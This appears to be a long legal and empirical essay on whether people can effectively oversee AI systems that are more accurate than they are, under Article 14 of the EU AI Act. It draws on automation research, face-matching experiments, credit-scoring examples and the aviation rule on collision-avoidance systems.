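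Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave two reasons why such monitoring goes wrong. An operator may not know what correct behaviour looks like at each stage of a complicated process unless she has special training or displays. And a computer that follows fully specified rules works faster and weighs more factors than she can, so she can't check in real time that it is following them. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, but if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, her judgement of its decisions is doubtful too. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

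Checking a credit model is easier than this in one way, because repayments give the bank a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. It is harder in another way, because an engineer wrote the plant controller's rules and can list them, while a credit model derives its rules from past loans, so nobody has a list of correct rules to check it against.

Staying attentive is also difficult. Bainbridge cites studies from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. An automatic alarm can monitor it instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plant managers often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, though Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The loan officer has more to do than an operator watching dials,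 but signing the fiftieth sound application of the day may not take much more thought than writing down a temperature.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well someone detects things in uncertain evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker treat the overseer's task as telling wrong outputs from right ones. They count unfair outputs as wrong, so somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness.

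Two rates describe such an overseer. Her hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she flags, and her false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that she flags. Neither means much alone, since she could reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything. Her sensitivity, written d′, combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. The formula assumes that every output makes her suspicious to some degree, and that wrong outputs make her more suspicious on average. Her levels of suspicion for right and wrong outputs overlap, and d′ is the distance between their averages. If d′ is 0, she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones.

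Langer and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from response bias, which is how suspicious she has to be before she flags something. A nervous officer and a relaxed one can have the same sensitivity and flag very different numbers of files.

Suppose an officer flags 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. Her d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9, which is respectable. She reviews 10,000 decisions by a system that is wrong 5% of the time, then 10,000 by a better one that is wrong 0.5% of the time.

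| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs she flags | 300 | 30 |
| Right outputs she flags | 475 | about 498 |
| All her flags | 775 | about 528 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 39% | 6% |

The officer is equally good at spotting errors in both columns. Her warnings are less useful with the better system because it makes fewer errors for her to find, while the number of correct outputs that look odd to her hardly changes. If the bank reversed every decision she flagged, it would make more errors in both cases than the system does alone.

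A flag could instead trigger a second look by a colleague. If he spends 20 minutes on each flagged file, he will need about 52 minutes to find each error in the weaker system and nearly six hours to find each one in the better system. With the better system, he will find nothing wrong in about 17 of every 18 files she sends him, and may well stop reading them carefully.

She could choose to flag only what strikes her as very suspicious. If she cut her false alarm rate to 0.5% with the same sensitivity, her hit rate would fall to about 25%. With the better system, about 12 of her 62 flags, or one in five, would be justified, and she would miss 38 of the 50 errors. To keep catching 60% of the errors and have half of her flags justified, she would need a d′ of about 3.0.

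The table probably overstates how many errors the officer would catch, because it assumes that she still catches 60% of them when errors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Papesh and Goldinger asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants missed 25% of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same effect among professionals. Much of it may be a change in response bias, since someone who has seen thirty matching pairs in a row comes to expect another. If so, the officer would also raise fewer false alarms as the system improved, but she would miss a larger share of the errors the bank appointed her to find.

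### People checking an accurate face-matching algorithm

Matching photographs of strangers is a good test of oversight because every pair has a known answer and the best algorithms beat most people. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) used this task in all five of its experiments. British volunteers judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84, for which some of them saw a computer's answer, "same" or "different", beneath each pair. The answers came from a real algorithm that had made no mistakes on the test, so Carragher and Hancock reversed a few of its answers on the pairs that were hardest for it to classify. In most of the experiments, they told participants exactly how accurate the system was and asked them to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

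In the first experiment, the system was right 97.6% of the time. The 53 people who saw its answers improved from 75% to 83%, while a control group without help stayed at 75%. Sensitivity, a measure here of how well people told same from different, rose from 1.67 to 2.34 in the group that saw the answers, compared with 3.96 for the system. The help was useful, but the participants would have done far better by copying every answer.

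At 83% accuracy, the average participant got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the system got only two wrong. At least a dozen of the participant's mistakes must therefore have come from reversing the system's correct answers. Participants also accepted some of the system's errors. When it wrongly labelled a pair "different", they were about 5 percentage points less accurate than people who had judged the same pairs with no label. When it wrongly labelled a pair "same", they were about 15 points less accurate.

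Carragher and Hancock expected people to do better if the system's errors were obvious. In their last experiment, one version of the system erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people get right unaided, and another erred only on the hardest pairs. Both versions were right 90.5% of the time. Participants could have beaten the first version by correcting its errors on the easy pairs and deferring to it on everything else. Instead, those using the first version scored 82.9% and those using the second scored 83.1%, both below the system alone. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell even on the easy pairs, though by less than on the hard ones.

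In a more encouraging result from the series, people working with a system that was right only 55% of the time did no worse than they had alone, even if the researchers hadn't told them how unreliable it was. They seem to have sensed that the system was bad without being able to tell reliably which of its answers were wrong. An overseer with the same limits might well notice that a scoring system had broken down, but she could not pick out an occasional wrong score.

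Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested whether people who trust the system make better use of it. They had 160 Americans judge 40 pairs alone and 40 with a system that was right 95% of the time. Accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. Their averages imply that participants corrected about 56% of the system's errors and reversed about 7% of its right answers, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. The imaginary officer, with her 60% and 5%, is therefore fairly realistic. Over 40 pairs, the average participant corrected 1.1 of the system's two errors and reversed 2.6 of its 38 correct answers.

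The 130 people who said they trusted the system gained more from it overall than the 30 who did not. But on the two pairs it got wrong, those who trusted it averaged only 1.06 correct when they saw its answer, compared with 1.55 on similar pairs they had judged alone. Those who did not trust it fell less, from 1.57 to 1.33. A bank that builds its officers' confidence in a good system can expect them to reverse fewer sound scores and miss more bad ones.

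Almost half of the participants equalled or beat the system's 95% accuracy, and 15 got every pair right. They tended to be better at matching faces unaided, at 86% against 79% for the rest. The system made only two errors, so luck must account for part of the high scores, and the test turned out to be easier than intended. Participants' confidence in their own ability had no significant connection with their accuracy, so a bank shouldn't choose its overseers by how confident they feel.

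In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how alike two faces were, some after being told that a person or a computer had already judged the pair. The earlier decision shifted their ratings by about the same amount whether it came from a person or a computer. A second loan officer who can see the first one's verdict is therefore exposed to the same influence as an officer who can see a computer's score. Time pressure probably makes this influence stronger, judging by the title of *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*.

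The way a system presents its output can help overseers a little. Mueller and colleagues used 160 pairs, only 16 of them mismatched, and a real system that judged all of them correctly. They told participants that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. None of the 110 participants matched its perfect score. One group saw only the verdict, "match" or "mismatch", and quickly drifted towards saying "match", which led them to miss more of the mismatched pairs. The other group saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 meant a match. They drifted less, and their confidence moved less when the score was close to 0.5. The score made them more cautious, but they were no better than the first group at telling the pairs apart. For a bank, this is a reason to show the officer a probability of default instead of the word "refuse".

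None of this was oversight at work. The participants were paid online volunteers who faced no consequences for mistakes. They also had only the two photographs to go on, whereas a loan officer can ask for a payslip. But professionals don't clearly do better at the basic task. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers scored the same on average as untrained people, with individual officers ranging from 57% to 95%. The physicians in Pakistan who followed planted errors in ChatGPT's advice had both medical degrees and AI training. Sterz and colleagues do point to cases in which human operators caught automated systems' mistakes, so people can do it, but much less dependably than a rule that relies on it would need.

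### Training, selection and fading skill

Training people to match faces has mostly had disappointing results. Carragher and colleagues, citing several studies by Towler and colleagues, describe the ability as rather resistant to training, though they note one of those studies as an exception. Sterz and colleagues report more generally that attempts to improve oversight with training and with confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits.

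Practice on the job does not reliably improve performance either. Mueller and colleagues mention German passport officers who outperformed novices, but longer-serving officers tended to do worse, which suggests that initial training or recruitment explained the advantage. The groups that reliably excel are forensic examiners, who compare faces for a living, and "super-recognisers", who have an unusual gift for faces. A bank would therefore learn more about candidates by testing them on old loans than by reading their CVs.

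Training can help more in lending than in face matching. Nobody can explain in words how to see that two photographs show the same stranger, but a trainer can tell a loan officer that the model has no field for seasonal income and does badly with people who have recently moved to the country. The officer then knows which applications to check more closely, but this won't do much for her judgement of ordinary applicants whose data are complete.

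Using a good system may also weaken the skill needed to oversee it. Bainbridge explained that people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and develop it only by acting and seeing the results. An operator who has watched an automatic process for years may have become inexperienced at running it, just when a fault calls for more skill than usual. She worried that the operators of her day, who had once run their plants by hand, were relying on skills that later generations would never acquire. A bank that introduces scoring this year has officers who remember deciding without it, but the trainees it hires in 2030 will lack that experience.

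Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) regard this as a central dilemma in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for oversight by 20 researchers from several disciplines. To show that expertise erodes even in safety-critical work, they cite, among other evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. It examined whether endoscopists, doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera, risked losing skill after working with AI at several centres. The study was observational, so it can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. But it fits Bainbridge's mechanism well, and one would not expect doctors who do colonoscopies every week to lose their skills.

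Lost skill lowers an overseer's sensitivity, and people may not notice while the system is working. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. In lending, the first option would mean less accurate decisions for the applicants whom officers judge without the score. The second suits a bank unusually well, because it can give officers old applications with the score removed, let them decide, and then show them whether the borrowers repaid. This harms no applicant and gives officers feedback they don't get in their daily work with the system.

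Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

### Faults a weaker expert can see

The experiments so far concern one kind of fault, a wrong answer to a single case from accurate data, but systems also go wrong in other ways. Gaube and colleagues say that successful monitoring depends on whether overseers have the right cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. For many faults, the cues have nothing to do with how well someone judges borrowers.

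| Fault | Example at the bank | What gives it away | Must the overseer judge borrowers better than the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad input | A couple apply jointly, but the file contains only one income | The payslips | No |
| Use outside the system's scope | A model built for household loans scores a sole trader's van | The instructions for use | No |
| Absurd result | Two nearly identical applicants get 0.03 and 0.60 | Comparing the two files | No |
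| Drift | The model's error rate creeps up as the economy changes | Results over thousands of loans | No |
| Subtle error in a hard case | An applicant whose real risk of default is 15% gets a score of 0.08 | Nothing in the file | Yes, unless she has information the system lacks |

An officer who is clearly worse than the system at predicting default can still find the first four faults. She needs to check documents habitually, understand the instructions for use well and, for drift, have somebody who collects the figures. A more accurate model does not necessarily have fewer of these faults, since its average accuracy does not show whether a clerk typed the income correctly.

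People do not reliably notice when a result is absurd. The volunteers who saw errors on easy pairs did not correct them consistently, even with both photographs in front of them. Anyone would catch some errors, such as a match between two people who appear to be of different sexes, which Mueller and colleagues note that face-matching systems sometimes produce. The officer is more likely to notice an odd score if she has read the file first and has some idea of what to expect.

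Drift is the reverse case, because it can't be seen in a single file but shows up across many, like the excess defaults among the self-employed borrowers. Someone comparing the totals can find it without being able to recognise one wrong score. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic oversight", which looks at many outputs and leads to retraining or redesign. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist reviews diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for drift.

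Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings steady until the controller can no longer cope. She therefore wanted the automatics to watch for unusual movements as well. A lender can hide a similar problem from itself. If it tightens its cut-off score every quarter to keep defaults at 3%, the default rate will look healthy while the scores become less reliable, and the main sign of trouble will be that the lender is refusing more people. The officers who take calls from refused applicants may notice this before the risk department does.

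The remaining errors are subtle ones in hard cases, which the weaker expert is worst placed to spot because she and the system tend to find the same cases hard. Carragher and Hancock compared people's unaided accuracy on each pair with the similarity score the real algorithm gave it. For pairs that showed the same person, the correlation was 0.56, so people struggled most where the algorithm was least sure. For pairs of different people, the correlation was weaker, at −0.27. On some of the hardest pairs, fewer than a third of participants were right, which is worse than chance. In cases like these, an overseer's disagreement with the system is little evidence that the system is wrong.

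The provider can sometimes make errors easier to find. If a model estimates its own uncertainty reliably, the bank can send the officer only the doubtful cases. Suppose the system that is wrong 0.5% of the time marks the 500 decisions out of 10,000 that it is least sure of, and these include 20 of its 50 errors. With the same hit and false alarm rates as before, she would flag 12 of those errors and 24 right outputs, so a third of her flags would be justified instead of 6%. She would read a twentieth of the files. But she would catch 12 errors instead of 30, nobody would review the 30 errors outside those 500 files, and her hit rate would probably be lower if she saw only difficult cases.

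Bainbridge also wrote that automatic systems should "fail obviously", because a gradual decline is hard to spot. And if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by a method and at a speed that the person can follow, even if a different method would work better. For a bank, this could mean replacing a more accurate model that the officer can't trace with a simple scorecard that she can add up. Then she could find the step at which she and the system disagree. Whether the scorecard is worth a few more wrong decisions depends on how many errors she would catch, and the face-matching results give little reason for optimism.

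Another old idea is to add artificial failures so that operators stay alert. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make the system itself seem to fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. The experiments on trust partly support her, since people who distrusted the system accepted fewer of its errors but gained less from its help.

If several people divide the work, each watching for faults they can see, no one person has to outdo the system. But when Gaube and colleagues worked through the oversight of a hiring system, they found that appointing two overseers created a risk that neither would feel responsible. They found the remedy was to define each person's role more clearly. At the bank, that means someone has to write down whether the loan officer or the data scientist checks that an applicant falls within the system's scope.

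## The argument that the oversight duty becomes impossible to meet

If an overseer misses most of a better system's subtle errors, a bank might conclude that nobody can comply with the oversight duty at all. The argument has four premises:

1. The Act requires an overseer who can understand the system's limits and detect its faults.
2. To do that, she has to judge whether its outputs are right.
3. Only someone at least as good at the task as the system can judge them.
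4. The system is better than anyone the deployer can assign.

If all four are true, no deployer of such a system can comply. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) comes close to making this argument. It surveys 41 policy documents on such oversight and concludes that people mostly can't do what the documents expect of them. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to control its quality. Green borrows Bainbridge's phrase for this, "an impossible task". But he was asking whether oversight works, so he doesn't discuss what follows for a company that is legally required to provide it.

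### How much the Act requires

*Human oversight of AI systems*, an In Principle article by the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło of the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, considers whether deployers have to oversee high-risk systems at all. Article 14 obliges only the provider, which must make oversight possible. Article 26(2) tells the deployer whom to assign to oversight but, read literally, doesn't require it to assign anyone. On that reading, a bank could avoid the difficulty of overseeing a system by having no overseer.

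Wojdyło rejects this reading. Article 26(1) requires the bank to follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in them. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to describe how they carry out oversight, which would make little sense if they could skip it.

A better objection is that the Act's wording does not require the overseer to catch every wrong score. She has to understand only the system's "relevant" limits, the provider has to enable her to do so only "as appropriate and proportionate", and under Article 14(2) oversight must "aim" to prevent or minimise risks.

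However, Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and in the European Commission's text, paragraph 4 begins "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3". Proportionality therefore governs how a provider achieves effective oversight, but doesn't permit ineffective oversight. Wojdyło also warns against using "appropriate" as an excuse to drop a measure. He would rather providers redesign their systems, even if that makes some of them less efficient.

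An overseer can be effective even if she misses most of a system's errors. If the system wrongly refuses 10 applicants in 1,000 and she brings that down to 7, she has made a real difference. So the first premise is true in the weaker form that the overseer has to detect enough faults to reduce the risk.

That still takes more than understanding the system's limits. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) describes an experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton in which people received advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation of the algorithm helped more of them spot the bias, but their decisions were no better on average. Walter concludes that recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. A bank officer who can list the system's weaknesses may therefore still fail to correct its bad advice.

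### Finding faults without judging each output

An overseer can learn about a system's faults from its track record, even if she can't tell whether any single output is right. EU medical device rules already allow some systems to operate without a person checking every case. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for its ChestLink software, indicating that it meets EU safety rules. When ChestLink classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, it issues the report without a radiologist looking at the image, and radiologists report the rest.

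A hospital that wants to know how often software like this misses disease could ask two radiologists to re-read 500 images, chosen at random from those the software reported as normal, and to order a CT scan for any patient they have doubts about. If they find no missed disease, the hospital can be 95% confident that the software misses disease in fewer than 0.6% of the images it clears. Getting that figure below 0.1% would require re-reading about 3,000 images without finding a miss. Neither radiologist has to be better than the software, because two careful readings, with a scan when in doubt, are better evidence than one routine reading.

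ChestLink received its CE mark under medical device law. The AI Act's oversight rules for such products apply only from August 2028, and the Commission may have limited them by then, so the example doesn't show that reviewing samples would satisfy Article 14.

Baum and Laux describe two kinds of human control that work this way. A person can review a system's logs every day or every week and correct how it behaves from then on. She can also set limits before it runs. Their example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can step in before it brakes, but someone can decide beforehand how sensitive the braking should be. Similarly, a hospital could raise the confidence level the software must reach before it may issue a report alone. But both kinds of control affect only future decisions, and Baum and Laux hold that oversight in the legal sense also requires real preparedness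 and capacity to intervene effectively.

Point (d) of Article 14(4) creates a further difficulty because it gives the overseer the power to set an output aside "in any particular situation". For Wojdyło, the review this requires depends on whether the output can be reversed. He imagines a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and expels those it classifies as cheating. A student can't get a missed exam back, so the overseer has to review each case before the system acts. If the output can be reversed, he thinks it may be enough to review the decisions that someone challenges, though best practice would be to review a sample of the others too.

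He thinks the second premise is closest to true for irreversible outputs, including those of some medical devices. A tumour that software misses in March may be much harder to treat in September. A refused loan is easier to reconsider, unless the family has lost its house in the meantime. Even an overseer who has to look at every case may step in for reasons that have little to do with whether the output is right. For example, she can refuse to use the software on a ten-year-old because its maker tested it only on adults.

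The second and fourth premises are also hard to defend together. To know that a system is better than the experts, someone must have compared both with the right answers, and the overseer can study that track record. A deployer that argues its system is too good to oversee therefore needs evidence that makes the system easier to oversee. For asylum claims, nobody learns the right answers, so nobody can show that the system is better than the officials.

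This reply has a gap, because the comparison may come from somewhere else, such as a test on difficult published cases from another country's hospitals. The overseer then knows that the system is better in general but doesn't know where it fails among her own patients.

### Checking an answer and producing one

The third premise is false as a general rule, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611 and says that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof relied on extensive computer calculations, and after years of work the referees reported that they were almost certain it was right but could not certify all the calculations.

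Hales then led the Flyspeck project, which rewrote the proof in a form that two computer programs, HOL Light and Isabelle, could check step by step. The team finished in August 2014. A program can check a proof this way without being able to find one, because it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to make sure that the final statement means what mathematicians mean by the Kepler conjecture and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't, but they can do this by reading a small part of the whole.

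Unlike a proof, a credit score doesn't contain all the evidence that it is right. A score of 0.08 means that about 8 in 100 borrowers like the applicant should default, so whether she repays can't show whether the score was right. The bank can check it only against the outcomes of many such loans, years later. For example, if the true default rate among these borrowers is 10%, the bank needs about 740 finished loans before it can expect the observed rate to differ from the score by two standard errors.

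In asylum cases, evidence of whether a decision was right hardly ever emerges, but an official can still check parts of the system's reasoning, such as whether a protest the claimant describes took place on the date she gives. The official can find out that the system relied on a false date without being better than it at judging claims.

Green argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one. An official who evaluates an algorithm's prediction has to judge something more accurate than her own view, and often can't see how the algorithm reached it. In-Mind gives the example of a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, which raises the question of how often the doctors could tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

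If the doctors' errors are independent of the system's, the doctors are in the same position as the loan officer. A doctor who is less accurate than the system would still be right in most of the cases it gets wrong, but she would disagree with it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. She needs a way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. A symptom that the patient mentioned only to her could be enough, but if she has only the same file as the system, she will rarely be able to tell.

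The word "task" in the third premise is also ambiguous. Laux (2023) points out in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that someone who audits a hospital's AI system may not need a full medical education, but does need advanced training in statistics to find biases in its treatment recommendations. She may be much worse than the system at choosing treatments but better than any doctor at noticing that it recommends surgery less often for women.

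### Better than whom

A system that beats the experts on average may still do worse than they do with some groups, such as the bank's self-employed borrowers. Walter also cites a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which staff screening calls about child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of an algorithm's wrong recommendations. Some of the scores were wrong because of a technical fault. The staff were mostly catching errors caused by that fault, which are easier to catch than the occasional errors of a system that is working properly.

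Even if the system beats every officer in every group the bank can measure, the fourth premise still compares it with people working alone. Laux noted that the proposed Act did not specify whether overseers may use AI themselves, and he thought they might have to. Wojdyło accepts such help as long as the person remains aware of how the system operates. A bank could buy a second model from another supplier and have its officer look closely at the applications on which the two models differ most.

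A second model gives the overseer limited help. If both models learned from the same credit bureau's records, they will make many of the same errors, and comparing them won't reveal those errors. Somebody also has to know whether the second model is any good. Checking it with a third model would raise the same question about the third. Counting the defaults among the borrowers each model approved answers the question and doesn't require expertise in lending.

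The fourth premise may also become truer the longer a deployer uses the system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years, stops writing her own, and may lose her ability to notice what a contract leaves out. A deployer that has let its experts' skills fade this way can't easily argue that no expert is good enough.

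The argument therefore holds for only one kind of fault, a subtle error in an ordinary case where the data are complete and the overseer knows nothing the system doesn't. She will miss most of these errors, or reverse too many correct outputs trying to catch them. Whether that puts the deployer in breach depends on what "effectively" means.

### Three readings of the duty

A court could read the oversight duty in at least three ways.

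| Reading | What the overseer needs | If the system is better than she is | Best support in the Act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The ability to tell whether an output is right | Nobody may sell or use it | "Effectively" in Article 14(1) | It bans systems for being accurate |
| Record-based | Knowledge of the system's measured limits, and the means to act on it | The deployer may use it where a record exists | "Capacities and limitations" in Article 14(4) | Subtle errors in single cases get through |
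| Formal | Training and an official role | The deployer may use it | The Act names no qualification or test | It protects hardly anyone |

The strict reading would make a system's legality depend on who works at the bank using it. A system that is right 84% of the time would be lawful at a bank whose best officer is right 85% of the time, and unlawful after an update that raised its accuracy to 95%. The provider would then have a reason to hold the update back. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and it would be odd if a provider broke Article 14 by making its system too accurate.

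The strict reading is more convincing when errors are irreversible and the system has no track record. A border agency that deported people on the advice of an unproven, opaque system could hardly claim that its overseer had understood the system's limitations.

Scholars who doubt that people can oversee algorithms generally don't conclude that better algorithms should be banned. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require the agency to justify it, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and win public approval. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, he thinks the algorithm may decide mostly or entirely alone, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, people should make it by default, and the algorithm should play a part only if research shows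 that it helps.

Predicting whether a borrower will repay is close to the first type, and deciding an asylum claim is clearly the second. Green wrote about public bodies, but a bank could use the same questions. It would then rely on the score to predict default and keep people in charge of decisions such as whether to give a customer in difficulty more time.

Walter disagrees with researchers who would abandon human oversight. He wanted the Act to require a test for every high-risk use, comparing outcomes with and without human oversight. If oversight failed to prevent harm or made it worse, the law should limit or prohibit it. Article 14 as adopted contains neither the test nor the limit. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* makes the related criticism that the Act assumes providers have designed their systems so that oversight will work.

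Under the formal reading, the bank sends an officer on a course, names her as overseer and has nothing more to do. This is easy, and the Act's vagueness encourages it. Laux observed that if pressing a stop button were enough to satisfy Article 14, oversight would be "a very thin requirement". The EDPS (2025) warns that just including a human in the process is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. A September 2025 post on Verfassungsblog argues more broadly that EU technology law puts people into automated processes in ways that may give only the appearance of oversight.

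The nominal overseer can also end up taking the blame. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the police who had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The human check made it easier for the people who had chosen the system to avoid answering for it.

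Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden who has written a commentary on Article 14, says staff are set up for failure when they are given formal responsibility without the understanding or time to use it (Leiden University, *Human in the loop*, 2026). In her commentary, she judges whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. An officer who is qualified only on paper meets at most the authority criterion.

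Formal rules can also contradict themselves. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, but not to let it determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it may never change a decision, and that it can improve decisions only by changing some of them. A bank creates the same problem when it tells officers to consider the score but never rely on it.

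The record-based reading is the most convincing of the three. It gives "effectively" some meaning, because an overseer who knows the record can act on it, for instance by refusing to use the system on applicants it handles badly or by reporting that its error rate has doubled. People can also do what this reading requires. But the Act doesn't oblige anyone to measure how well the officer and the system work together. Laux thought that reading such a test into the Commission's proposal would go too far, and the adopted Article 14 is no more explicit on this point.

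Laux proposes assuming that overseers will fail and designing institutions accordingly, for example by rotating auditors, having groups make decisions together and requiring public justification. After lawmakers adopted the Act, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argued that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance. An officer who knows about automation bias may still rely too much on the system if they have only four minutes per file. The paper also argues that authorities will find it hard to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias.

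The record-based reading can't work in the usual way for asylum claims, because there is no record of how often the system is right about them. The relevant limitation is that nobody knows how accurate it is. An official who understands this should treat the system's output as one unproven opinion and decide the claim herself.

### The wider context

Wojdyło's answer to the impossibility argument is more fundamental. He accepts that AI systems may exceed human abilities in some areas, but holds that only humans can understand the broader context in which the systems operate and identify the risks they may pose. On this view, overseeing a system does not require outperforming it. The European ethics guidelines that the Act builds on start from respect for human autonomy, so people should have the final say over how AI is used, however accurate the systems are.

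Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, treats the Commission's proposal as the first general and sharply worded requirement for human oversight of AI in European law. Sterz and colleagues quote her saying that human centricity, as people now broadly understand it, also aims to protect individual rights and increase well-being. Judged by those aims, an overseer who predicts badly could still do much of the job. Fink thinks people are bad at checking the accuracy of algorithms but can give those affected the hearing, or "ear", to which they are entitled. She thinks oversight works best when its goals match what people do well.

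The claim that only humans grasp the context is stronger than the evidence for it. Sterz and colleagues describe it as a hope that people may be better at weighing ethical considerations or judging unusual cases. The skilled bail judges who beat the algorithm used facts about defendants that it didn't have, but they were only one judge in ten. In the recruitment experiment, AI interviewers gathered more useful information about applicants than the human recruiters did, so software can acquire some of the context too.

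The system can also narrow the context that the overseer supplies. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. When they saw a risk score, they gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, and people usually don't notice such shifts. A judge who is meant to consider a defendant's children and job may consider them less after seeing his risk score.

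Part of Wojdyło's claim doesn't depend on human skill. If a bank has to choose between slightly fewer defaults and treating newcomers to the country more equally, even perfect predictions of default wouldn't settle the choice. Someone has to make it and answer for it. But a person can do that job well and miss every wrong score, so this part of the claim shows that the overseer is useful, but it doesn't show that she protects anyone from errors. In the podcast interview that Leiden University summarises, Fink similarly warns against making a person the last safeguard against a disastrous decision.

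### When the rules put the machine first

Aviation regulators have already decided that when a machine gives better advice than a human expert, pilots should follow the machine. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and issues an instruction to climb or descend when a collision is less than a minute away. In July 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. The passenger jet's system had instructed its crew to climb, but the air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, while the cargo plane was descending on its own system's advice.

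The EU's rules of the air, in Regulation (EU) No 923/2012, require pilots to follow the collision avoidance system even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilots report that the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

The rule takes the decision away from one expert and leaves the pilots a narrow reason to refuse, since they may see a mountain that the system doesn't know about. A bank could adopt a similar policy for credit scores by telling officers to follow the score unless they can name a relevant fact that it missed or a sign that it discriminates. The bank couldn't remove the override button, because Article 14(4)(d) covers overriding the system in "any particular situation", but as their employer it could tell officers when to use it.

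Laux discusses a stronger version of this, which engineers call hard automation. Some aircraft manufacturers let the flight system overrule the pilot, while others always leave the final decision to the pilot. He thought that hard automation of some steps might be compatible with Article 14, especially if lawmakers adopted the Parliament's exception for interference that makes performance worse. Lawmakers did not adopt it, so providers of high-risk systems would have a weaker legal case for using hard automation.

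Banking is only partly comparable to aviation. The collision-avoidance systems on two aircraft coordinate with each other, so one crew that disobeys can defeat both, and the crews have no time to discuss it, whereas a loan officer can take an hour to call an applicant's employer. The aviation rule shows that European regulators are willing to put a machine's advice above an expert's, but it is weak evidence of how a court would read Article 14, because aviation has its own safety law.

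### Whether EU law excuses an impossible duty

If a court adopted the strict reading, a bank might argue that nobody has to do the impossible. The Court of Justice treated that maxim as a general principle of EU law in *Scuola Elementare Maria Montessori* (2018). General principles apply whenever the AI Act does, as Fink argues for public authorities in a January 2025 post on Verfassungsblog.

But the judges apply the maxim strictly. In the Montessori case, Italy had given church bodies and others an unlawful exemption from property tax. The Commission excused Italy from recovering the money because Italy's tax and land records didn't show who owed what. The Court annulled that part of the decision because the Commission hadn't examined whether Italy could recover at least some of the money by other means. By the same logic, a bank would have to show that it had tried other staff, a team,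 a second model and a narrower use of the system before it could call oversight impossible.

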